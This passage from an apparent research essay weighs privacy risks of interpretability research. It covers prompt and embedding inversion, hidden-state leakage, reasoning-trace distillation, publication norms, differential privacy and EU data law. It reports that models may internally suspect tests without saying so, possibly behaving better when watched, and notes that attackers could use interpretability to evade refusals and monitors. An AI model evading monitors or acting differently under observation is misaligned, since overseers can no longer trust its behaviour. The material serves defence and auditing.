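An operator can block most of these attacks by not returning probabilities. Returning probabilities for only 20 tokens also helps if customers can't use other options to obtain the rest, because the one-token attack needed almost the entire distribution to work well. Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and choose words without any randomness. Later work suggests that this isn't foolproof either. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, reconstruct prompts from the text of a single reply and report better results than earlier methods. They look for any prompt that would produce a similar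 reply, so a successful reconstruction may not be what the user wrote. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) also starts from text but assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for services that run open models such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

A reader can also infer the prompt from a reply without any special method. If a chatbot answers, "Ibuprofen can raise your lithium levels", anyone who reads the answer can guess most of the question.

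### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. For the lithium question, the model might write that the user probably has bipolar disorder, that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, and that the answer should suggest asking a pharmacist. A pharmacist could use the trace to check the medical claim, and a researcher could use it to see that the model had inferred a diagnosis, which might otherwise take a probe or an activation decoder to discover. Someone who stole the trace could read the diagnosis just as easily.

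Competitors can use a model's reasoning traces to train a copy of it, which is called distillation. According to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), tens of thousands of traces can be enough to give another model comparable reasoning ability. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) says that such copies sometimes outperform the original at a fraction of the cost. Distillation is a greater commercial threat than the theft of a final layer, which does nothing useful on its own. It is also a safety concern because the copies often lose the original model's safety training.

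*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped returning their models' reasoning in plain text, and attributes this to the risk of copying and the exposure of safety mechanisms. Anthropic also published a post on detecting and preventing distillation attacks in February 2026.

A summary is a common substitute for the full reasoning trace, but it is less useful to outsiders. *Hiding in Plain Sight* warns that summaries can introduce false statements and obscure important steps. A summary of the lithium trace might include only the check for drug interactions, so a researcher would not learn that the model had inferred a diagnosis. Summaries also may not fully prevent copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) examines whether a competitor can copy a model using only final answers or short summaries,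 and calls for stronger defences.

As a compromise, *Information-Preserving Reformulation* proposes rewriting traces so that people can still follow them but other models learn less from them, for example by putting each conclusion before the steps that led to it. This would suit a pharmacist who wants to check the advice, but it would be less suitable for a researcher studying how the model reached its answer, because the rewritten trace no longer shows the order in which the model wrote the steps.

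## Does publishing interpretability research add to the risk?

OpenAI and Google could change their interfaces after researchers found a leak, but withdrawing a paper doesn't remove what people have already learned from it. Interpretability researchers have debated since at least 2022 whether to publish all their findings. They mostly worried about helping companies build more powerful AI sooner, and rarely discussed privacy.

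### The debate about capabilities

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported interpretability research but urged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI capabilities. Soares, who works on AI safety, guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings and that secrecy would slow its growth. But Soares thought that if the field succeeded, it would probably discover major capability improvements before it made AI safe. Soares therefore suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who would share findings freely and promise not to use them to build more capable models.

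Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that many interpretability tools give defenders an advantage. The idea comes from biosecurity, where better ventilation protects people from viruses without anyone having to learn more about making them. Hobbhahn expected general methods for understanding neural networks to help safety more than capabilities, but saw almost no such advantage in a detailed understanding of one specific phenomenon.

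A year later, Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, concluded that there was no general answer. They knew of two papers on improving AI models that were motivated mainly by interpretability research, and of very few other capability gains from it. This didn't reassure them much, because interpretability might have been too primitive to help anyone. They proposed that researchers publish low-risk work widely and show their riskiest findings to a few trusted people first. For work in between, they suggested posting on a forum read mainly by people who care about safety. They considered fundamental insights into neural networks the riskiest, and detection methods such as probes less risky.

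Hobbhahn and Chan also collected other researchers' opinions. One contributor, named only as Richard, thought publishing almost all of this research was clearly good. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, cared more about which projects people choose, because he thought research that would directly cause harm if published was probably not worth doing. Another contributor, Lucius, expected that understanding a model well enough to detect deception would also make large capability gains possible, and wanted organisations to develop secure ways of sharing research before they needed them.

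A commenter replying to Soares argued that secrecy has greater downsides than people realize when they think of interpretability as a search for one big insight. Interpretability also produces tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily.

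### Why privacy changes the answer

These conclusions don't automatically apply to privacy. Building a more powerful model requires understanding how models work, but finding out what the lithium user asked only requires a tool for extracting details from hidden states, even if it's useless for understanding the model. A probe for psychiatric diagnoses would be near the safe end of Hobbhahn and Chan's scale, yet it could be very useful to an insurer with stolen hidden states. A new theory of how neural networks learn might be no help to the insurer, even if it is near the dangerous end.

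Warnings about privacy risks also need to reach people outside the research community. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that most of a project's direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small community of researchers, so narrow circulation would preserve much of it. But a clinic that stores embeddings of patients' messages isn't part of that community. If researchers had told only each other that attackers could invert embeddings, the clinic would have gone on treating its embeddings as harmless.

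### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. This framework fits privacy better because it applies to any kind of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe developed it in response to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text.

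A publication adds little to the risk if attackers would have found the result anyway, or if they can't use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the research but not to do it themselves. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. An idea mostly helps experts who hadn't quite thought of it. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

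Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new and they can act on it. Whether they can act depends on whether a solution exists, how many people will work on one, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. For example, a company can change its own website in a day, but it can't make thousands of other companies change their databases.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often used to defend risky publications, that someone else would soon publish the same thing, because everyone in a field could use it at once. They recommend asking what decision the whole field should make. The leak through output scores partly supports both views. Finlayson and colleagues published in the same month as Carlini and colleagues, so neither group could have kept the weakness secret for long by staying silent. But a shared practice of warning companies first would have given defenders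 time to respond, whichever group was first.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. This reason is weaker for the attacks on embeddings, hidden states and output scores, which exploit computer systems that operators control. Their framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a publication that harms security could still be worthwhile.

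### Flaws without a quick patch

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this often works because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

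Flaws in physical locks can be hard to fix once they are published. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete solution was to replace the whole system of locks, and no one could do that for every affected building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of acting irresponsibly.

A few companies could reduce the leak through output scores by changing their own interfaces. The leak through hidden states appears harder to fix. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 ways of adding random noise to a single hidden state, with an attacker who tried to pick out the matching text from a large collection. None made the hidden state even moderately private while keeping it moderately useful.

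One type of noise worked only against an attacker who ignored how the noise was distributed. That attacker identified the right text 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other types of noise that disturbed the model's predictions about as much. An attacker who took the distribution into account was right every time. Publishing the details of such a defence would make it ineffective, so an operator that used it would be relying on secrecy.

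Bell also proved that this kind of noise can't protect against every possible difference between hidden states. In the worst case, the strength of the signal left for the attacker is at least

ρ²d / 2K,

where d is how many numbers the hidden state contains, K is how much the noise may disturb the model's predictions, and ρ limits how much the differences themselves affect those predictions. The operator has to spread a fixed amount of disturbance over all d directions, so a larger hidden state gets less protection in each. Doubling d doubles the minimum signal. The bound covers more differences than real texts produce, so it doesn't fully explain the 1,536 failures, but it is a good reason not to expect a simple fix from better-chosen noise.

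Bell did reach the middle ground with a redesigned model, trained from scratch, that was somewhat worse at predicting text. An operator can't add this defense to an existing model, and Bell tested it only up to 1 billion parameters. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a less drastic approach, in which small trained components on the user's device alter the hidden states before a cloud server receives them. The components would add less than 1% to the model's parameters, and the design assumes the attacker knows exactly how the components work, which avoids the mistake in Bell's example.

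Protecting hidden states could also make them harder to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) examines this problem in GPT-2 small by scrambling the model's internal structure and measuring how well interpretability tools still work. A defence that stops a contractor from reading users' prompts might also stop an outside auditor from finding out what the model has inferred about those users.

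A recent case outside interpretability shows what companies may do when a flaw can't be fixed quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Newer cryptographic standards don't have these weaknesses, but the companies don't expect to finish moving all their own systems to them until the first half of 2027. Secrecy can only give people more time to switch, because two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

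With hidden states, by contrast, operators have no patch, but they can encrypt stored states, delete old ones and stop sending them to contractors who don't need them. They will do this only if they know that hidden states reveal what users typed. A public warning can therefore help defenders even when no fix exists.

### Six kinds of exposure compared

The table applies the framework to the attacks in the earlier sections.

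| What leaks | Where the attack came from | What the attacker needs | Defence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Security researchers' attacks, applied to the output of interpretability methods | Explanations from a service, or a copy of someone's report | Less detailed or altered explanations, which protect training records better than they protect the model |
| Embeddings | Research on privacy and language, with earlier work on inverting image models as a precedent | Stolen embeddings and, usually, queries to the embedding model | Noise and rounding, both weak or untested against a prepared attacker; access controls |
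| Hidden states | Security research and, separately, theoretical work on how models represent text | Hidden states, plus the weights or examples from the same model | Encryption or scrambling in storage; no simple fix while another party computes with them |
| Membership in training data | Genetics and security research; later tests borrowed probes and attention patterns from interpretability | The record to be tested, plus text, probabilities or internals from the model | Fewer passes over the same data; training with differential privacy |
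| Memorised details | Security research; an interpretability method later increased the leakage | Generated text for the basic attack, weights for the stronger one | Training with differential privacy; suppressing internal features, which anyone with the weights can undo |
| Output scores | Security research and work on the limits of language models | An ordinary customer account | Changes to a few companies' interfaces, which made the attack more expensive |

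These attacks relied on interpretability to different degrees. Explanations can leak information only because researchers developed methods for producing them. The method for making a model reveal more memorised details also depends directly on finding a direction in its hidden states. The attack on output scores, however, used ordinary linear algebra. One of its inventors, Arthur Conmy, had also worked on interpretability, but that work played no visible part in the attack.

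The history of attacks that recover text from hidden states suggests that withholding interpretability research would not have prevented them. Dong and colleagues, who are security researchers, published such attacks about three months before Nikolaou and colleagues published their proof. Nikolaou and colleagues presented the proof mainly as a result about how language models represent text, with benefits for transparency and interpretability. They didn't define a full model of an attacker, though they mentioned leaked caches and shared servers as places where their algorithm would apply. Their work still helped attackers who had the right access, because it made recovery exact and supplied a proof and code.

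### What outsiders can and can't do

The requirements in the access column are the best reason to think that publication adds little risk for most users of closed models. The attack that Słowikowski and Majewski describe needs both the weights and the hidden states, and an outsider who reads their paper has neither for a commercial chatbot. The operator's staff may have both, but they can often read the conversation without an attack. The paper matters more to a contractor who receives hidden states but is not supposed to see the text.

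Some attacks also work without access to a model's internals. A customer can test whether a model trained on a document by asking the model to continue it, and can sometimes reconstruct a hidden prompt from the replies. Attackers can also partly replace the gradients that once made explanations look especially dangerous. Carlini and colleagues recount that Jagielski and colleagues estimated gradients from a service's ordinary outputs by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changed. Other researchers then extended such attacks to deeper networks. These attacks don't work on commercial language models, partly because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

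These examples show that many attacks would remain available if interpretability research were withheld. Publishing it could still add to the risk, because a method that uses a model's internals can take less effort or reveal more. Such methods often recovered substantially more memorised details for anyone who had the weights. For membership inference, the best controlled comparison of probes with older methods found only a small improvement.

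### Open weights and ready-made tools

Open models weaken the argument about access, because anyone can download their weights. This makes little difference to the lithium user, whose hidden states an attacker would still have to steal. But if a developer trains a model on the clinic's files and releases the weights, those weights may contain patients' details. Someone who reads about a method for extracting memorised details can apply it immediately, and the developer can't limit or detect the attempts. Publication therefore adds most to the risk when a released model contains private training data.

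Attacks designed for models with public weights can sometimes work on closed models too. Dong and colleagues point out that companies often adapt a public model because training a large one from scratch is so expensive. Their attacker first checks whether the target comes from a known model and, if so, builds a substitute and uses it to run those attacks. This won't always work, and a substitute with the wrong weights made a later attack on stored caches much weaker. Still, if a company customises an open model, keeping the new weights secret may not be enough to protect its users.

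Released tools matter most to people who have access but little skill or money. For example, a replication of the original attack on embeddings recovered far fewer short texts when the right trained inversion model was unavailable, though a more capable attacker could have trained one.

Activation decoders further reduce the skill required, because their output is in plain English. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to answer questions about a model's hidden states. They report that it can accurately reveal user attributes the model has inferred. An auditor could use it to check whether a chatbot treats people differently because of their sex or religion, but someone with stolen hidden states could use it to profile the chatbot's users without knowing how to train a probe.

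The same tools help defenders with few resources. A small hospital is unlikely to have anyone who can write an inversion attack, but its staff might be able to run a published one on their own embeddings and recover patients' names. This could persuade the hospital to protect the embeddings when a theoretical warning had not.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to published attacks. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, Cursor's security notes take embedding inversion into account, and Harvey designs its storage with the threat in mind. But the response is uneven, because each company with an embedding database has to act for itself. Researchers could notify every service they knew to be vulnerable to the attack on output scores, but they couldn't identify every business that stores embeddings, so a public paper was probably the only practical way to reach most of those businesses.

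### What researchers and companies say now

Interpretability researchers have recently acknowledged that their work can be misused, but they rarely discuss privacy in detail. In their large survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the field's techniques "inherently dual-use". They warn that publishing the mechanism behind a model's refusals could help attackers avoid triggering it, and that attackers who knew which internal features a monitor watched could design inputs to evade it. They recommend withholding some detailed analyses and working with developers to fix problems before publication. But they oppose restricting interpretability research itself, because openness lets other people check results and discover failures.

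None of the examples in their discussion of malicious use involves recovering private data. This omission matters because their advice works best when one developer can fix the problem. A company can retrain a model whose refusals are easy to bypass, or add another safeguard, but it can't recall embeddings that someone has already stolen.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, deals with privacy more directly. Its ethics statement says that such methods could in principle help with reverse engineering, but that the work provides no new way to recover training data. The researchers analysed only aggregate statistics and did not look for individual examples or sensitive attributes. This assessment of the study is reasonable, but it does not address what others could do with the same kind of tool. The work on memorised details showed that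 a later group can turn a general method for finding features or directions into one that increases leakage.

Security researchers have given the clearest warning about interpretability in practice. Dong and colleagues imagine a safety auditor who receives users' hidden states for a legitimate check and secretly keeps them. The risk here comes from using an interpretability method as intended, and it would exist even if the method had never been published.

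AI companies treat interpretability tools differently from their strongest models. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (CSET, 2026), a note from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an April article in *TIME* on how leading companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models, including Claude Mythos, because of possible misuse in cybersecurity and biology. About two weeks after the article, Anthropic released its activation decoders for open models. The announcement doesn't discuss the risk of someone using a decoder on other people's data.

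The difference in treatment is defensible. A model that can find software flaws may be dangerous to anyone with an internet connection, whereas a decoder can't be used to spy on people without the hidden states computed from their inputs. But this argument depends on operators keeping hidden states private, so it weakens as more of them share the states with auditors and cloud providers.

### No documented misuse so far

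Outside research, there appears to be no documented case of someone using an interpretability method or a released decoder to steal private data or copy a model. Researchers carried out the attacks described in earlier sections, mostly on public datasets and models they controlled. The nearest real-world problem is distillation, which Anthropic has published advice on detecting, but a competitor can distill a model from its ordinary answers alone.

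The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A thief who has copied a database of embeddings can invert them on a private computer, where the database's operator can't see it. If the recovered texts later appeared online, investigators might assume the thief had stolen the texts directly. Attacks on hidden states are also recent, and few companies have shared hidden states with outsiders for long.

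Another, more reassuring explanation is that companies often store the original text on the same systems as its embeddings or hidden states, and a thief who can read the text has no reason to reconstruct it. This doesn't apply to companies that protect the text carefully but leave the vectors with a contractor because they believe the vectors are safe.

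## Choosing what to release and with which safeguards

A laboratory that wants others to check a new interpretability method can publish the method but keep the trained tools private, letting a few outsiders use them on its own servers. Each restriction prevents some misuse, but it also stops outsiders from checking or building on part of the work.

### What each option costs

If a laboratory publishes the paper, code and trained tools together, researchers can use all of them, but the laboratory can't withdraw them later. Full release is easiest to justify when the tools are for models whose weights are already public.

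Publishing the method without the artefact delays attackers who can't train their own, but it also delays honest researchers, as Seputis and colleagues found when they lacked the right inversion model. The problem is worse for expensive methods, such as training a natural language autoencoder for a large model. Few university groups could afford to do this, so most would struggle to check a paper about one without the finished decoder.

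When a laboratory releases artefacts only for open models, anyone can test the method, but outsiders can't check what the laboratory found with it on its own models. For example, a decoder released for Llama doesn't let them check what Anthropic reports about Claude.

Notifying affected companies first delays publication by a few months. This worked for output scores, where a few companies could reduce the leak themselves. A laboratory that found a flaw in embeddings could warn the main database suppliers and ask them to tell their customers, but it couldn't wait for every customer to act.

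If a laboratory gives access only to vetted researchers or auditors, the artefact stays on the laboratory's machines and the laboratory can withdraw access. However, the laboratory then chooses its own critics, and researchers without well-known employers may find it hard to qualify.

Withholding the work altogether has the greatest drawbacks, because nobody else can check it and defenders learn nothing from it. A laboratory can often avoid these drawbacks by publishing how much an attack recovered and which defences failed, without releasing the working tool.

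### Reasons developers have given

Anthropic released its code and decoders so that other researchers could try natural language autoencoders and develop them further. It didn't explain why it released no decoders for its own models, but the method's design suggests a strong reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of the decoder as copies of the model under study. The half that writes descriptions has the model's full architecture, and the half that rebuilds hidden states has every layer up to the one that produced those states. A decoder for Claude would therefore be a further-trained copy of Claude, and publishing it would reveal most of what Anthropic keeps secret about the model.

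With *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind released a collection of sparse autoencoders for studying its open Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped researchers would use it to debug unexpected behaviour, audit AI agents, and develop defences against problems such as false statements, flattery and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* argues more broadly that open access, transparency and collaboration are essential to safe and beneficial AI.

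Producing Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters in total. Few outsiders could repeat that, so publishing only the method would have helped them much less. The release probably helps attackers less than other outsiders, because an attacker with hidden states from one layer of one model would need only a small part of the collection and might be able to train that part themselves.

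A dictionary of learned features reveals less about a model than a natural language autoencoder does, because it is a separate network rather than a copy of the model. If a company released one for a closed model, outsiders would learn the model's hidden size, since each feature is a vector of that length, but not its weights.

In cryptography, Anthropic published one set of attacks and withheld another less than five months later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for attacking some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, and wouldn't say exactly when they had made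 the discoveries. The clearest difference between the two cases is whether anyone was relying on the broken systems, though the companies didn't present this as a rule.

A laboratory can similarly ask whether anyone holds data that an interpretability tool would make readable. The comparison is imperfect because the US government backed the December warning, so people could act on it without seeing the attack. A laboratory that warns companies about their embeddings or hidden states usually has only its published evidence to persuade them.

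### What each safeguard protects

Oksuz and colleagues match each defence against explanation-based attacks to the asset it protects. The table extends this approach to embeddings, hidden states and decoders.

| Safeguard | People in the training data | Users whose inputs the model processes | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with differential privacy | Limits what anyone can learn about one record | No protection | No protection |
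| Query limits | Slow down repeated tests | No protection once a report or vector has leaked | Slow down copying that needs many queries |
| Storage and access rules | Protect stored records, but not details the model has memorised | Protect saved explanations, embeddings and hidden states | Protect the weights until the owner releases them |

Differential privacy is the only one of these safeguards that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure T has this property at level ε if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

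P(T(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(T(D′) ∈ S).

Differential privacy limits a membership test's true-positive rate to at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, although versions used in practice allow a small probability that this limit fails. Ignoring that probability, if an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's file was in the training data, a positive test can raise this to at most 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the maximum is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no privacy, though real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

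The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If ε is 1 and the clinic stores a patient's five visits as five records, the factor for that patient is e⁵ instead of e, and the insurer's certainty could reach 99.3%. The clinic should therefore ask the developer to protect whole patients instead of single visits.

Interpretability tools that use only the finished model can't weaken this guarantee. Oksuz and colleagues credit Patel and colleagues with making this argument for explanations. It also applies to decoders, so a laboratory could train one on the model's hidden states for public texts without revealing more about the patients than the model already does. Training the decoder on the clinic's files would use those records again, outside the guarantee.

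The lithium question is in neither D nor D′, so the inequality doesn't limit what its hidden states reveal. It also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Liu and colleagues found that practical settings of this protection could substantially damage both a model's accuracy and its explanations.

Query limits work best against attacks that need a lot of data. Neuronpedia's default limit is 120 descriptions an hour, so describing one layer of a 4,000-token conversation would take more than 33 hours, but describing one layer of a 12-token question would use only a tenth of an hour's allowance.

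A service that hosts a decoder can protect users better by accepting only text and computing the hidden states itself. Someone who has stolen hidden states then cannot submit them for decoding. The operator should also run the model without its usual hidden prompt, because the decoder might describe that prompt.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend protecting saved explanations with ordinary security measures: access controls, encryption, deletion dates and access logs. The same measures suit embeddings and hidden states. They do not help once people have downloaded an artefact, so a laboratory has to test it for private information before releasing it.

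### Data protection law

These decisions also have legal consequences in the European Union. The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a laboratory would have far fewer duties if its model or stored vectors counted as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the law applied consistently across countries, considered AI models in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator.

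The EDPB (2024) concluded that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries, even by accident. The opinion makes it much harder to argue, as Hamburg's data protection commissioner did, that weights are not personal data.

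Testing can't easily show that a model meets this standard. Suppose a developer tries to extract the details of 300 of a clinic's 4,000 patients and fails every time. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 40 patients. The EDPB also warns that when a model passes such tests, this is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Regulators should therefore look at how the developer trained the model, including any use of differential privacy, and at records of who tested it and how. If the records don't support a claim of anonymity, a regulator may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

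Releasing a model can change the result of a privacy assessment. The EDPB accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. It also points out that measures applied to a model's outputs may reduce leakage through queries but not stop someone who has the model itself from extracting data.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) deal more directly with stored data. Under them, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do to identify people. This doesn't help a company that sends embeddings to a contractor and keeps the original texts. Because the contractor acts on the company's behalf, the EDPB would judge the embeddings from the position of the company, which can identify its users. If an independent research institute received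 the same embeddings for its own purposes, the EDPB would judge them from the institute's position.

Even then, the institute couldn't rely on its own lack of skill if it could easily hire someone to invert the embeddings. A contract that forbids inversion could supplement technical protection but not replace it, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one.

The guidelines also suggest that developers compare a model with a version trained without a particular person's record, much as the definition of differential privacy does. This would show whether the model reveals something about that person or only about people in general. A chatbot would connect lithium with bipolar disorder even if it had never seen the clinic's files, so this connection reveals nothing about the patients. If it can name a patient's diagnosis only after training on that patient's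 file, it contains information about that patient.

Publishing an attack can change the legal status of data that someone else already holds. Embeddings of identifiable people's messages might have been anonymous in the hands of an institute that received them before anyone knew how to recover the messages. The EDPB says data becomes personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and it recommends periodic reassessment. It also expects AI agents to make these attacks cheaper, but it still encourages researchers to develop and share expertise on re-identification.

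These rules may change. The public consultation on the draft guidelines was due to end on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also revising the GDPR itself. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their proposal would also expressly let companies use personal data to develop and run AI models without asking for consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". The member states' position is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

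### Internal access for auditors

An auditor who sees only a model's replies can miss what the model represents internally but doesn't write. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had opportunities to do damage while writing code, such as by deleting important files. It never wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of its hidden states showed such suspicion 16% of the time. On a popular coding benchmark, the figure was 26%. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an auditor who sees only its replies may trust its good behaviour too much.

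Nobody can check these percentages directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the measured suspicion fell when they made the tests more realistic, as it should if the descriptions are at least partly right.

Anthropic's experiment on a model with a hidden motive is weaker evidence for giving auditors internal access, because it compared interpretability tools and didn't measure what an auditor would miss by seeing only the model's replies. It does suggest that access to hidden states may be of little use without a good way to read them.

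Auditors can do much of this work without receiving users' hidden states, because they can write their own test prompts. To learn how often Claude suspected a test during ordinary use, Anthropic also ran the decoder on real conversations from users who had allowed the company to train on their data. It found signs of suspicion in less than 1% of those conversations. A laboratory could give an outside auditor a summary figure like this without sharing the hidden states. Even this use deserves care, because a user who agreed to training may not have expected a tool that can describe their gender or occupation.

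If an auditor needs users' hidden states, its legal obligations under the draft guidelines depend on its role. An auditor that follows the laboratory's instructions has the legal duties of a contractor. An independent auditor has to judge from its own position whether the data is personal, and with a decoder available, it would struggle to argue that the hidden states were anonymous.

### Illustration: a decoder for a deployed chatbot

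In this invented case, a laboratory runs a closed chatbot, which it made by further training an open model on its own data and a bipolar clinic's files. It built a natural language autoencoder for the chatbot and found that the chatbot infers users' diagnoses without mentioning them. It wants to publish a paper, the code and the decoder so that others can check this finding.

The laboratory's reviewers soon approve the paper and code. The method has been public since May 2026, so another description of it would help attackers very little. The reviewers ask for one change because two of the paper's examples quote real users. The researchers replace those examples with invented messages.

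The decoder takes longer to review. Half of it started as a copy of the whole chatbot, so publishing it would release an altered version of the chatbot. The researchers then trained the decoder only on public texts and hope that this erased the patients' details. The reviewers check by generating 200,000 texts with it and comparing them with the clinic's files, and they find the phone numbers of 31 patients.

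This finding reverses the decision. Once people had downloaded the decoder, no query limit or access rule could protect those patients. The decoder clearly fails the EDPB's test for anonymity, and the chatbot probably does too. Even without the phone numbers, the reviewers would have had good reasons to refuse. Competitors would have received most of the chatbot, and anyone holding its hidden states would have gained approximate weights for recovering users' prompts.

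The researchers propose training a new decoder on the original open model, which contains none of the laboratory's data, and publishing that instead. But a decoder often works on fine-tuned versions of its model, so this one might also decode the chatbot's hidden states. The reviewers therefore ask who has copies of those states, and learn that a hosting contractor keeps the last hidden state of every user's message for 30 days so that a probe can flag dangerous requests.

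The reviewers measure the marginal leakage by writing 400 messages, each implying one of 20 medical conditions without naming it. A tester with only the stored hidden states and public tools identifies the right condition 36% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With the new decoder, the figure is 41%. Chance could easily produce a five-point difference in a test of this size, so the reviewers see little sign that releasing the decoder would add to the risk.

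They worry more about the 36%, because the contractor's log exposes users regardless of what the laboratory publishes. The laboratory changes its system so that the contractor keeps only the probe's output. It then deletes the old hidden states before releasing the decoder for the open model.

The laboratory would have been justified in delaying the release if public tools had identified the condition 6% of the time and the decoder 41%. Deleting its own log would not have been enough, because other companies run customised versions of the same open model and some may store hidden states. The laboratory would have needed to warn the companies it could find and give them time to act.

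Outsiders still can't check the finding about the chatbot itself, so the laboratory lets two outside auditors send test messages to its servers. The original decoder describes the resulting hidden states there, and the auditors receive only the descriptions. The laboratory logs their requests because the decoder might reveal a patient's details to someone who typed in the patient's name.

The auditors have to trust that the laboratory is testing the same model it offers to the public. They can partly check this if the laboratory gives them output scores from both the tested model and the public one, since the scores of two models with the same final layer lie in the same linear subspace.

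If the laboratory had already published the chatbot's weights, withholding the decoder would have done little to protect the patients, because anyone could have extracted their phone numbers from the chatbot. The laboratory's most urgent task would have been to tell the clinic.
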